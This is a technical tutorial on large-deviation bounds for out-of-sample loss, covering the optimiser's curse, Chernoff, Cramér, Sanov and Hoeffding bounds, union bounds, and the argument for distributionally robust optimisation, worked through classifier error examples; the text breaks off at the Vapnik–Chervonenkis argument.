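# Large-deviation bounds on out-of-sample loss and the case for distributionally robust training

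## Why does training loss understate the loss on new data?

A model usually has a lower loss on the data used to fit it than on new data from the same source. This matters when people use the training loss to forecast the loss on new data. Large-deviation theory, the branch of probability that deals with how quickly rare events become rarer as samples grow, bounds how often such a forecast is too low. Operations researchers have also used the theory to argue for distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the worst average loss over a set of distributions close to the data instead of the average loss on the data.

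A loss function gives a number $\ell(\theta, z)$ for each model $\theta$ and data point $z$, and the number is large when the model does badly on that point. For a classifier the simplest choice is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate. If $P$ is the distribution that generates the data, the population loss of a model is its expected loss under $P$:

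$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta, Z)].$$

Other names for it are true loss and out-of-sample loss. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows $P$. What people have is a sample $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and from it they can compute the empirical loss

$$L_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta, z_i).$$

The training loss, or empirical loss, is the expected loss under the empirical distribution $P_n$, which puts weight $1/n$ on each of the $n$ samples. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model $\hat\theta$ with the lowest empirical loss. Shalizi (2019), in *Evaluating Statistical Models*, calls it the simplest strategy for estimation, and it covers both least squares and maximum likelihood. In operations research it is called sample average approximation.

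A classifier that mislabels 100 of 1,000 independent samples has an empirical loss of 10%. This is an unbiased estimate of the population loss if the classifier was fixed before the samples were drawn, as with a fresh test set, though it can still be too low by chance. If the classifier was chosen because it did well on these same samples, the estimate is also biased downwards.

### One fixed model

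For a model chosen in advance, each sample's loss is an independent draw with mean $L(\theta)$, so the empirical loss equals the population loss on average. That is a statement about the average miss, and it leaves open how often the miss is on the unwelcome side. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, answer this with the central limit theorem. The scaled error $\sqrt{n}\,(L_n(\theta) - L(\theta))$ converges to a normal distribution with mean zero, and half of that distribution lies below zero. Therefore

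$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \Pr\big(L(\theta) > L_n(\theta)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The example uses a very simple loss, the value of a random number, but the reasoning applies to any loss with finite, nonzero variance. More data shrink the gap between the training loss and the expected loss on new data, but they do not make the training loss less likely to be the lower of the two.

Suppose the classifier's population error really is 10%. The number of mistakes in 1,000 samples then has mean 100 and standard deviation $\sqrt{90} \approx 9.5$, so the observed error rate is typically off by about one percentage point. A limit theorem says nothing definite about 1,000 samples, but there is an exact bound for this case. Doerr (2017), in *An Elementary Analysis of the Probability That a Binomial Random Variable Exceeds Its Expectation*, proved that a binomial count with $n$ trials and success probability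 $p \geq 1/n$ (and below 1) strictly exceeds its mean with probability greater than

$$\frac{1}{2} - \sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi k (n-k)}}, \qquad k = \lfloor np \rfloor.$$

For the count of correct labels, with $n = 1000$ and $k = 900$, this means the classifier's measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy with probability above 45.8%. With 100,000 samples the bound rises to 49.6%, but the typical gap between the two accuracies shrinks tenfold, to about 0.1 percentage points.

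### A model chosen from the same data

Selection adds a second source of error, which biases the training loss downward. Shalizi writes the empirical loss as the population loss plus sampling noise, $L_n(\theta) = L(\theta) + \eta_n(\theta)$, where the noise has mean zero for any fixed model. ERM minimises the sum, so the model it selects is likely to have both a low population loss and negative noise.

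Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, prove the direction of the bias by imagining a second sample. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two independent samples of the same size from the same source, with $\hat\theta_D$ and $\hat\theta_{D'}$ the models that ERM picks on each. Write $L_D$ for the empirical loss on $D$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat\theta_{D'})\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[L_{D}(\hat\theta_{D'})\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[L_{D}(\hat\theta_{D})\big].$$

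The equality holds because $\hat\theta_{D'}$ was chosen without using $D$. For that model $D$ is a fresh test set, and the expected loss on a fresh test set equals the population loss. The inequality holds because $\hat\theta_D$ is by definition the model with the lowest loss on $D$, so no other model, including $\hat\theta_{D'}$, can do better there. The left side is the expected population loss of a model chosen by ERM, whether it was trained on $D$ or $D'$, since the two have the same distribution. The right side is the expected training loss, which is therefore no larger than the expected population loss.

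This proof requires only that the expectations exist and that the two samples are independent. The losses can be unbounded and the sample can be small. However, the proof gives only the sign of the gap. The gap can be zero, for instance when the same model has the lowest training loss on every possible sample.

The minimum of $L_n$ is no larger than $L_n(\theta')$ for any fixed model $\theta'$. *Non-indexability of the Stochastic Appointment Scheduling Problem* (2017) takes expectations of both sides to show that the average training loss of the ERM model is no larger than $L(\theta')$, even when $\theta'$ is the best model in the class. The ERM model's loss on new data is at least that of the best model (the difference is its excess risk), so on average its training loss is no larger than its loss on new data. The same paper cites a 1999 theorem by Mak and co-authors that the bias, meaning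 the gap between the average training loss and the best model's loss on new data, never grows when one adds a sample. The bias may shrink slowly, though, and numerical experiments in *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) show cases in which it is still significant at large sample sizes.

Decision analysts call the effect the optimiser's curse, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. In their illustration, quoted on the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page, an analyst compares three options that each have a true value of zero. The estimates are unbiased, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate overstates the option's value by 0.85 on average.

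The size of the curse depends on how close the options are. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper, the expected disappointment is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper understated the middle figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error. At a separation of one standard deviation, the analyst picks the right option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by about half a standard deviation on average.

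The same arithmetic applies to classifiers with the sign reversed, because the best classifier is the one with the lowest error. If three classifiers each have a population error of 10%, make their mistakes independently, and are evaluated on the same 1,000 samples, the lowest of their measured errors will average about 9.2%. With a hundred such classifiers, the lowest will average about 7.7%, even though they all still have a population error of 10%. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same hard cases, so their measured errors are correlated and the effect is smaller.

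Each field seems to have discovered this effect independently. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list the error-maximisation effect, optimisation bias and overfitting as names for it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds the winner's curse and post-decision surprise.

In machine learning this effect is called overfitting, and the range of candidate models is often enormous. Shalizi fits polynomials of degree 0 to 9 to twenty points scattered around a parabola. The training error falls with each added degree, because every polynomial of a lower degree is also available at a higher one. On twenty thousand fresh points, the quadratic does best and the high-degree curves do far worse.

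Language models show the same divergence during training. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained small models for many passes over fixed sets of 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Training loss kept falling, while loss on held-out text reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose. This goes further than the exchange argument, which only establishes a gap between the two losses and would still hold if both fell together.

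### Disappointment, with and without a margin

Statisticians usually judge an estimate by its squared error, which treats a forecast that is two points too high like one that is two points too low. Someone about to deploy a classifier may not be indifferent. If the forecast is 10% and the error turns out to be 8%, the plans still hold. If it turns out to be 12%, the staff who handle mistakes may be too few, or the system may break a limit that it was supposed to respect. Van Parys and colleagues therefore count only the cases in which the actual loss exceeds the predicted one. They call this event disappointment and its probability the out-of-sample disappointment:

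$$\Pr\big(L(\theta) > \hat L(\theta)\big),$$

where $\hat L(\theta)$ is whatever forecast one computes from the sample. The forecast may be the empirical loss, but it need not be. The model $\theta$ may be fixed in advance or chosen from the data, in which case it is random too.

Low disappointment alone does not make a forecast useful, since a forecast of 100% error has zero disappointment but is useless. Overestimates can also cause harm that the definition of disappointment leaves out, because a user with a strict error limit may reject a good classifier. Van Parys and colleagues therefore look for the smallest forecast that keeps disappointment low.

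The plain empirical loss fails that test. For a fixed model it disappoints about half the time, and for an ERM model it does at least as badly. To see why, let $\theta^*$ be the best model in the class and suppose that its empirical loss happens to fall below its population loss. Then

$$L_n(\hat\theta) \leq L_n(\theta^*) < L(\theta^*) \leq L(\hat\theta),$$

so the chosen model disappoints as well. The first step holds because $\hat\theta$ minimises the empirical loss, the last because $\theta^*$ minimises the population loss. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a comparison of this kind to connect the optimiser's curse with overfitting, and note that the probability of being too optimistic does not vanish as the sample grows.

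Their next step is the usual remedy, which is to allow a margin. Instead of asking whether the population loss exceeds the empirical loss at all, one asks whether it does so by more than some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$:

$$\Pr\big(L(\theta) > L_n(\theta) + \varepsilon\big).$$

For a fixed model, the probability that the observed error understates the population error by at least a given margin falls exponentially to zero as the sample size grows. Suppose a classifier has a population error of 12%. The chance that it makes 100 mistakes or fewer on 1,000 samples, an observed error at least two percentage points too low, is about 3%. The chance that it makes 1,000 or fewer on 10,000 samples is below one in a billion. The chance that the observed error is below 12% by any amount is close to one half in both cases.

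This works only if the margin stays fixed as the sample size grows. If the margin shrinks in proportion to the standard error, the gain disappears. For example, a margin of one standard error leaves a disappointment probability of about 16% at every large sample size.

### Relative entropy and the worst case

Adding a constant margin to every model's training loss changes the predicted loss on new data but not which model is chosen. DRO uses a margin that depends on the model, based on the other distributions that could plausibly have produced the sample. Identifying those distributions requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

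The measure that large-deviation theory supplies is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For distributions over finitely many outcomes it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)},$$

with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. In the running example there are two outcomes, wrong and right, with empirical frequencies 0.10 and 0.90. Compare them with a distribution $Q$ under which the classifier is wrong 12% of the time:

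$$\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|Q) = 0.10 \log\frac{0.10}{0.12} + 0.90\log\frac{0.90}{0.88} \approx -0.0182 + 0.0202 = 0.0020.$$

Multiplying this relative entropy by the 1,000 samples gives about 2. Since $e^2$ is a little over 7, the observed sample is about seven times as probable under an error rate of 10% as under one of 12%. For an error rate of 20%, the relative entropy is 0.037, and the observed sample is almost impossible at that rate. Relative entropy depends on the order of its arguments, so swapping the 10% and the 20% gives 0.044 instead.

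An ambiguity set is a set of distributions that one is prepared to take seriously, here all those within some radius $r$ of the empirical distribution. The robust loss of a model is its worst expected loss over that set, and DRO chooses the model whose robust loss is lowest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \,:\, \mathrm{KL}(P_n\|Q) \leq r} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, Z)].$$

The general idea is older than its use in machine learning. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand. Ambiguity sets defined as neighbourhoods around the data came much later. When $r = 0$, the set contains only $P_n$, and DRO is the same as ERM.

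Suppose the data come in two kinds, easy and hard, and that 10% of the 1,000 samples are hard. The classifier of the running example gets every easy case right and every hard case wrong, so its empirical loss is 0.10. A second, more cautious model has a loss of 0.11 on every case, measured on the same scale. ERM selects the first model. Let the ambiguity set contain every distribution with $\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|Q) \leq 0.002$. By the calculation above, the share of hard cases can then range from about 8.2% to 12%. The first model's loss equals that share, so its robust loss is 0.12. The second model's loss is 0.11 whatever the share, so DRO selects the second model.

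DRO's choice of the rival is correct if more than 11% of cases in the population are hard. If the sample was accurate and the share is 10%, the other model is better. The average loss is then 0.01 higher per case than it would have been with that model, although it does not exceed DRO's forecast.

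## How fast does the risk of underestimation fall as data grow?

If someone fixes a model before seeing the data, the chance that its empirical loss falls short of its population loss by a given margin shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. Large-deviation theory gives the exact exponent, but this does not guarantee a good bound at 1,000 samples. For a classifier that makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 samples, the upper limits that the standard bounds give for its true error range from 12.5% to 16.4%.

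### Chernoff's bound

Let $L$ be the population loss of the fixed model, $L_n$ its empirical loss on $n$ independent samples, and $\ell$ its loss on a single random sample. Chernoff's bound limits the probability that $L_n \le x$ for some value $x < L$. *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* (Mulzer, 2018) starts with the usual textbook proof, which applies Markov's inequality to an exponential. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random variable $Y$ reaches a level $a > 0$ with probability at most $\mathbb{E}[Y]/a$.

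For any $\lambda > 0$, the quantity $e^{-\lambda n L_n}$ is large when the empirical loss is low, so

$$\Pr(L_n \leq x) = \Pr\big(e^{-\lambda n L_n} \geq e^{-\lambda n x}\big) \leq e^{\lambda n x}\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda n L_n}\big].$$

Since $nL_n$ is a sum of $n$ independent losses, the expectation on the right is a product of $n$ equal factors:

$$\Pr(L_n \leq x) \leq \Big(e^{\lambda x}\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda \ell}\big]\Big)^n.$$

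This holds for every positive $\lambda$, so one can pick the value that makes the bracket smallest. The result is

$$\Pr(L_n \leq x) \leq e^{-n I(x)}, \qquad I(x) = \sup_{\lambda \geq 0}\big\{-\lambda x - \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda \ell}]\big\}.$$

The function $I$, called the rate function, is zero at $x = L$ and grows as $x$ decreases below $L$. So as the data grow, the probability of a large underestimate falls faster than that of a small one.

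For a classifier with error rate $p$, the loss is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda\ell}] = 1 - p + pe^{-\lambda}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$e^{-\lambda} = \frac{x(1-p)}{p(1-x)},$$

and substituting this back turns the rate into a relative entropy:

$$I(x) = x\log\frac{x}{p} + (1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-p} = \mathrm{kl}(x\|p).$$

The lower-case $\mathrm{kl}$ is shorthand for the relative entropy of two distributions over the outcomes "wrong" and "right".

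If the classifier's true error is 12%, the bound on the probability that it makes 100 or fewer mistakes on 1,000 samples is tightest at $\lambda$ of about 0.205, where it equals $e^{-1.99}$, or 13.6%. Choosing $\lambda = 0.1$ gives a weaker but still valid bound of 23%. With $\lambda = 1$ the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

Another of Mulzer's proofs shows more clearly why relative entropy appears. Any sequence of 1,000 right and wrong answers with at most 100 mistakes is at least $e^{1.99} \approx 7.3$ times as probable under an error rate of 10% as under one of 12%, because this ratio is smallest at 100 mistakes and grows as mistakes decrease. Together, these sequences have probability at most 1 under the 10% rate, so their total probability under the 12% rate is at most $1/7.3$, which is 13.6% again.

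The actual probability is 2.7%, so the bound is about five times too large. At 10,000 samples, the bound is 2.2 in a billion and the actual probability is about 0.16 in a billion, so the bound is about 14 times too large.

### Cramér's theorem

One might suspect that a cleverer argument would find a better exponent. Harald Cramér's theorem of 1938 rules this out. In the form that Landsman (2026), in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*, gives for the lower tail,

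$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\log \Pr(L_n \leq x) = -I(x) \qquad \text{for } x \leq L.$$

Chernoff's bound already shows that the probability decays at least this fast. To show that it decays no faster, the proof changes the distribution of the losses. For finitely many outcomes $i$ with losses $\ell(i)$, define the tilted distribution

$$P_\lambda(i) = \frac{P(i)\,e^{-\lambda \ell(i)}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \sum_j P(j)\,e^{-\lambda \ell(j)},$$

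which puts more weight on outcomes with low losses. Choose $\lambda$ so that the mean loss under $P_\lambda$ is exactly $x$. By the law of large numbers, an average close to $x$ is then typical under $P_\lambda$, even though it is rare under $P$. Going back to $P$ multiplies the probability of each such sample by about $e^{-nI(x)}$, so the event keeps roughly that much probability. For a classifier with 12% error, tilting to a mean of 10% simply produces a classifier with 10% error.

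Convergence to the limit is slow. For the classifier with 12% true error and an observed error of 10% or less, $I(x)$ is 0.0020. The actual value of $-\frac{1}{n}\log\Pr(L_n \leq x)$ is 0.0036 at 1,000 samples, 0.0023 at 10,000 and 0.0020 at 100,000. Multiplying the probability by a constant or by $n^2$ would not change the limit, because the logarithm of either factor, divided by $n$, tends to zero. Cramér's theorem alone therefore does not determine how likely an underestimate is at a particular sample size.

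### Sanov's theorem

Cramér's theorem concerns an average. Sanov's theorem, from 1957, concerns the whole empirical distribution $P_n$, that is, how often each outcome occurred. Suppose there are $d$ possible outcomes, and let $A$ be a set of distributions over them. The finite-sample half of the theorem is the bound

$$\Pr(P_n \in A) \leq (n+1)^d\, \exp\!\Big(-n \inf_{\nu\in A} \mathrm{KL}(\nu\|P)\Big).$$

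Here $P$ is the true distribution, and $\nu$ ranges over empirical distributions that the sample might produce. In an ambiguity set, by contrast, the empirical distribution is fixed and the candidates for the true distribution vary. Van Parys and colleagues state the bound for every sample size and every measurable set $A$.

The proof, which Landsman gives in full, counts types. A type is the empirical distribution of some sequence of $n$ samples. Many sequences have the same type, because their order does not matter. A sequence of type $\nu$ contains outcome $i$ exactly $n\nu(i)$ times, so its probability is

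$$\prod_i P(i)^{n\nu(i)} = e^{-n\left(H(\nu) + \mathrm{KL}(\nu\|P)\right)}, \qquad H(\nu) = -\sum_i \nu(i)\log\nu(i),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. To count the sequences of type $\nu$, imagine that $\nu$ itself had generated the data. Each of them would then have probability $e^{-nH(\nu)}$, and since probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, there are at most $e^{nH(\nu)}$ of them. Multiplying the number of sequences by the probability of each cancels the entropy:

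$$\Pr(P_n = \nu) \leq e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|P)}.$$

Finally, a type consists of $d$ counts, each between 0 and $n$, so there are at most $(n+1)^d$ types. Summing the bound over the types in $A$ gives Sanov's bound.

The counting argument also gives a matching lower bound, which *The concentration game* (2026) includes. Each type has probability at least $(n+1)^{-d}e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|P)}$. Since $(n+1)^d$ grows only polynomially, the exponent is exact for most sets that matter in practice, but it can be wrong for very thin sets. If $A$ contains only the distribution with an error rate of exactly $1/\pi$, no sample can have that error rate, because observed error rates are ratios of whole numbers. The probability is therefore zero even though the relative entropy is finite.

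### From distributions back to averages

The average loss is a function of the empirical distribution, so Sanov's theorem should reproduce Cramér's. The event $L_n \leq x$ means that $P_n$ lies in the set of distributions with mean loss at most $x$. The easiest member of this set to reach has mean exactly $x$, and the claim is that

$$\min\big\{\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|P) : \mathbb{E}_\nu[\ell] = x\big\} = I(x).$$

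To prove it, take any $\nu$ with mean loss $x$ and compare it with the tilted distribution $P_\lambda$ that has the same mean. Since $\log(P_\lambda(i)/P(i)) = -\lambda\ell(i) - \log Z_\lambda$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|P) = \mathrm{KL}(\nu\|P_\lambda) - \lambda x - \log Z_\lambda.$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $\nu$. It is never negative and is zero when $\nu = P_\lambda$, so the minimum is $-\lambda x - \log Z_\lambda$. This equals $I(x)$, because the $\lambda$ that gives $P_\lambda$ the mean $x$ also optimises Chernoff's bound.

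With two outcomes, only one distribution has a given error rate, so there is nothing to minimise. With three, many distributions can have the same average loss. Suppose a classifier incurs a loss of 1 for a serious mistake and 0.5 for a minor one, and makes each kind 10% of the time, so that its population loss is 0.15. A sample could have an average loss of 0.10 because serious mistakes happened to occur half as often as usual. The relative entropy of that sample's distribution is 0.0169. The tilted distribution with the same average loss has 6% serious and 8% minor mistakes, and its relative entropy is lower, at 0.0137. A general result from Landsman implies that when $n$ is large, nearly all of the rare samples with an average that low have frequencies close to the tilted ones.

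### Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities

Cramér's rate depends on the whole distribution of the losses, which nobody knows. Practical inequalities replace it with a lower rate that depends on less. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality is

$$\Pr(L_n \leq L - \varepsilon) \leq e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

When the losses lie in a range of width $w$, the exponent becomes $-2n\varepsilon^2/w^2$. The inequality uses only this range and follows from Chernoff's bound in two steps.

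The first step uses the convexity of $e^{-\lambda\ell}$, which puts the curve below the straight line between its endpoints at $\ell = 0$ and $\ell = 1$. This gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda\ell}] \leq 1 - L + Le^{-\lambda}$, with equality for a loss that is always 0 or 1. Such a loss therefore has the largest Chernoff bound among all losses in this range with the same mean, so the rate $\mathrm{kl}(x\|L)$ is valid for all of them. The second step is Pinsker's inequality, which for two outcomes is $\mathrm{kl}(x\|p) \geq 2(p-x)^2$. It holds because the derivative of $\mathrm{kl}(x\|p)$ with respect to $p$ is $(p-x)/(p(1-p))$, and $p(1-p)$ is never more than $1/4$.

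The second step makes the bound much looser when errors are rare. If a classifier has 10% error, its 0-1 loss on a single prediction has variance 0.09, but Hoeffding's inequality uses the worst-case value of 0.25. For small margins, its exponent is therefore too small by a factor of about 2.8, so the same assurance requires about 2.8 times as many samples.

Bernstein's inequality uses the variance $\sigma^2$ as well as the range. For losses between 0 and 1,

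$$\Pr(L_n \leq L - \varepsilon) \leq \exp\!\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon}\right).$$

For small margins, the exponent in Bernstein's bound is close to the Gaussian exponent $\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)$. But when the variance is near its maximum of 0.25, the extra term in the exponent's denominator makes Bernstein's bound slightly weaker than Hoeffding's.

In the example with serious and minor mistakes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a rate of 0.0050 for a sample average of 0.10 when the true mean is 0.15, and Bernstein's gives 0.0105. The binary relative entropy $\mathrm{kl}(0.10\|0.15)$, which uses the range and the mean, gives 0.0109. Cramér's rate is 0.0137. At 1,000 samples, Hoeffding's bound on the probability of an average this low is 0.7%, while Chernoff's bound with the full distribution is about one in a million. We can compute Chernoff's bound here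 only because the example specifies the full distribution. For a loss that is always 0 or 1, the mean determines the distribution, so the binary relative entropy equals Cramér's rate.

### An upper limit for 100 mistakes in 1,000

In practice one has the observed error and wants a limit on the true one. The way to get it is to rule out every error rate under which so few mistakes would be too improbable. At 95% confidence, this means ruling out every $p$ for which the bound on the probability is below 5%. With Chernoff's bound, the largest surviving error rate is

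$$U = \max\Big\{p \geq L_n : \mathrm{kl}(L_n\|p) \leq \frac{\log 20}{n}\Big\},$$

which inverts the rate function in its second argument. Before the sample is drawn, the chance that $U$ will come out below the true error is at most 5%.

For 100 mistakes in 1,000, the right side is $2.996/1000 = 0.0030$. At $p = 12.5\%$,

$$\mathrm{kl}(0.10\|0.125) = 0.10\log\frac{0.10}{0.125} + 0.90\log\frac{0.90}{0.875} \approx -0.02231 + 0.02535 = 0.00304,$$

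which is just over the threshold, and the exact solution is 12.48%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of $\sqrt{2.996/2000} = 0.0387$ and a limit of 13.9%. Bernstein's needs the variance, but for a classifier each candidate $p$ comes with its own variance $p(1-p)$, and the limit is 12.7%. With graded losses one would have to estimate the variance, which takes some extra margin.

With $d = 2$, the prefactor in Sanov's bound raises the threshold from 2.996 to $2.996 + 2\log 1001 = 16.81$, more than five times as much. Solving $\mathrm{kl}(0.10\|p) = 0.01681$ then gives $p = 16.4\%$.

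The last column of the table instead assumes a true error of 12%. It gives the number of samples at which the probability of observing an error of 10% or less, as calculated by each method, falls to 5%.

| Method | What it uses | 95% limit after 100 mistakes in 1,000 | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial probability | Whole distribution | 11.7% | about 750 |
| Chernoff (relative entropy) | Whole distribution | 12.5% | about 1,500 |
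| Bernstein | Range and variance | 12.7% | about 1,700 |
| Hoeffding | Range | 13.9% | about 3,700 |
| Sanov, prefactor $(n+1)^2$ | Whole distribution | 16.4% | about 10,800 |

The exact method in the top row computes the binomial probability of 100 mistakes or fewer and finds the error rate at which it equals 5%. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) calls this John Langford's binomial tail inversion and notes that today's computers do it easily. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argued that people who report classification results should switch to such a test set bound. For a fixed classifier and a fresh test set, there is little reason to use anything else. The other bounds are useful because they have simple formulas and extend to losses other than 0 or 1. All of these limits need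 a correction if someone chose the classifier using the same 1,000 samples.

### Where the prefactor comes from

Sanov's limit is almost four percentage points above Chernoff's. Both have the same exponent, so the whole difference comes from the prefactor, and most of it is avoidable. The bound $(n+1)^d$ overcounts the types because it ignores the requirement that the counts add up to $n$. *Information Inequalities via Ideas from Additive Combinatorics* (2023) gives the exact number, $\binom{n+d-1}{d-1}$, which is $n+1$ for two outcomes. A sample of 1,000 therefore has 1,001 possible error rates, whereas the bound allows about a million. Using the exact number lowers Sanov's limit to 14.7%.

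*Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) shows that for two outcomes a prefactor of 2 is enough to bound the probability that $\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|P)$ exceeds a given value. The 2 covers both observed errors that are too low and those that are too high. Only errors that are too low matter for disappointment, and for those the prefactor is 1. The limit falls to 12.8% with a prefactor of 2 and to 12.5% with a prefactor of 1, which is Chernoff's bound again.

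The bound holds without a prefactor when the event is defined by a limit on the average loss, however many outcomes there are. *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) explains this with an identity for sets defined by constraints on averages, in which $-\log\Pr(P_n \in A)$ equals $n$ times the smallest relative entropy plus a second, nonnegative relative entropy. Dropping the second term gives $\Pr(P_n \in A) \le e^{-nI(x)}$. For the 12% classifier with at most 100 mistakes in 1,000, the first term is 1.99 and the second is 1.63, which accounts for the whole gap between Chernoff's 13.6% and the true 2.7%.

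The prefactor matters more when $A$ has an awkward shape and there are many outcomes. With ten outcomes and 1,000 samples, even a bound that uses the exact count of types as its prefactor gives no information about the event $\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|P) \geq \varepsilon$ unless $\varepsilon$ is above 0.049. A bound by Mardia and colleagues lowers this threshold to about 0.031. *Chernoff-type Concentration of Empirical Probabilities in Relative Entropy* (2020) likewise reduces the prefactor to roughly its square root when the number of outcomes is fixed and the sample is large.

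### When the exponent wins

Balsubramani (2020), in *Sharp finite-sample concentration of independent variables*, calls the limit form of Sanov's theorem "not directly useful" for a finite sample. A comparison with Hoeffding's inequality shows how many samples may be needed before Sanov's better exponent gives a tighter bound. For the probability of observing an error of 10% or less when the true error is 12%, Sanov's rate is 0.0020 and Hoeffding's is 0.0008. But Sanov's bound has a prefactor of $(n+1)^2$, which makes it weaker than Hoeffding's until about 16,000 samples, when both bounds are already near two in a million.

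When the confidence level is fixed instead of the margin, Sanov's margin shrinks more slowly than Hoeffding's or Chernoff's. At 95% confidence, Sanov's threshold contains the term $2\log(n+1)$, which grows with the sample size, while the thresholds for the other two bounds stay at 2.996. For an observed error of 10%, Sanov's bound lies 6.4 percentage points above the observed error at 1,000 samples, and Chernoff's lies 2.5 points above it. At a million samples, the margins are 0.24 and 0.07 points, so the ratio has grown from 2.6 to 3.2.

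Even Chernoff's bound remains too wide at a fixed confidence level as the sample grows. In large samples, its 95% margin is about 2.45 standard errors, whereas the normal approximation gives 1.64. This is consistent with Cramér's theorem, which describes errors of a fixed size as the sample grows. A 95% margin shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the central limit theorem describes errors of that size.

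## What changes when the model is chosen from the same data?

The 12.5% limit for a classifier that makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 samples holds only if someone fixed the classifier before seeing the samples. If a search picked it from a million candidates by their scores on those samples, the same method gives a limit of 16.4%. The limit is higher because it has to hold for all the candidates at once, so that it covers whichever one the search picks.

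### Why the fixed-model bound fails

Chernoff's bound requires a model's losses on different data points to be independent, so that the expectation of the exponential splits into $n$ equal factors. This step fails under ERM because the selected model $\hat\theta$ depends on the whole sample, so its loss on any one point also depends on all the others.

Choosing the model from the same data can make the fixed-model limit much too low. Suppose a million classifiers each have a population error of 12% and make their mistakes independently of one another. The best of them will typically make only about 73 mistakes on 1,000 samples. For 73 mistakes, the fixed-model formula gives a 95% upper limit of 9.5%, which is below the true error in practically every repetition of the experiment.

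Liu and colleagues describe the usual repair. If the ERM model's training loss is too low by more than $\varepsilon$, then at least one model in the class has a training loss that is too low by more than $\varepsilon$. Hence

$$\Pr\big(L(\hat\theta) > L_n(\hat\theta) + \varepsilon\big) \leq \Pr\big(\text{some } \theta \text{ has } L(\theta) > L_n(\theta) + \varepsilon\big).$$

The right side does not depend on how the model is chosen, so a bound on it, called a uniform bound, covers every training algorithm that returns a model from the class, including one that stops before reaching the minimum.

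### The union bound

With $M$ models, the event on the right is a union of $M$ events, and its probability is at most the sum of theirs. To keep the sum below $\delta$, allow each model a failure probability of $\delta/M$. Chernoff's bound then says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier whose true error exceeds its observed error satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(L_n(\theta)\,\|\,L(\theta)\big) \leq \frac{\log (M/\delta)}{n}.$$

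The models can share the same samples and make the same mistakes, because adding up probabilities requires no independence between the events.

For $M = 1{,}000{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 1000$, the right side is $16.81/1000$. Solving $\mathrm{kl}(0.10\|p) = 0.01681$ gives the limit of 16.4%. This matches the limit from Sanov's bound because the prefactor in that bound, $1001^2$, is also about a million. Using exact binomial probabilities instead of Chernoff's bound lowers the limit to 15.9%. For the best of the million classifiers above, which made 73 mistakes, the corrected Chernoff limit is 13.0%, above the true 12%.

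The limit depends on the number of candidate models only through its logarithm, so it rises from 14.7% with a thousand candidates to just 17.8% with a billion. With a million candidates, about 5,600 samples with the same observed error would bring the limit back to 12.5%.

However, $M$ has to count every model that the search could have returned on any sample, including those it never tried on this one. A classifier with a single adjustable 32-bit number has 4.3 billion versions, and the limit on its error is 18.0%. In *PAC-Chernoff Bounds*, Masegosa and Ortega (2025) trained a small Inception network, an image classifier with 1.8 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For 32-bit parameters and the 50,000 training images, $\log(M)/n$ is about 805, so even if such a network makes no training mistakes, the union bound only limits its error to $1 - e^{-805}$.

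### Classes with infinitely many models

For an infinite class, the sum of failure probabilities can be infinite, even though many of its models label the data identically. For example, there are infinitely many classifiers that split the plane with a straight line, but they can produce at most 999,002 different labellings of 1,000 points. The growth function $\Pi(m)$ is the largest number of labellings that a class can produce on $m$ points. For straight lines it is $m^2 - m + 2$.

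The union bound cannot be applied directly to the 999,002 different labellings to get the 16.4% limit again, because the sample itself determines which lines represent them. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a way around this problem, which they published in full in 1971. Their proof uses an imaginary second sample of the same size, on which the models have empirical losses $L'_n$.

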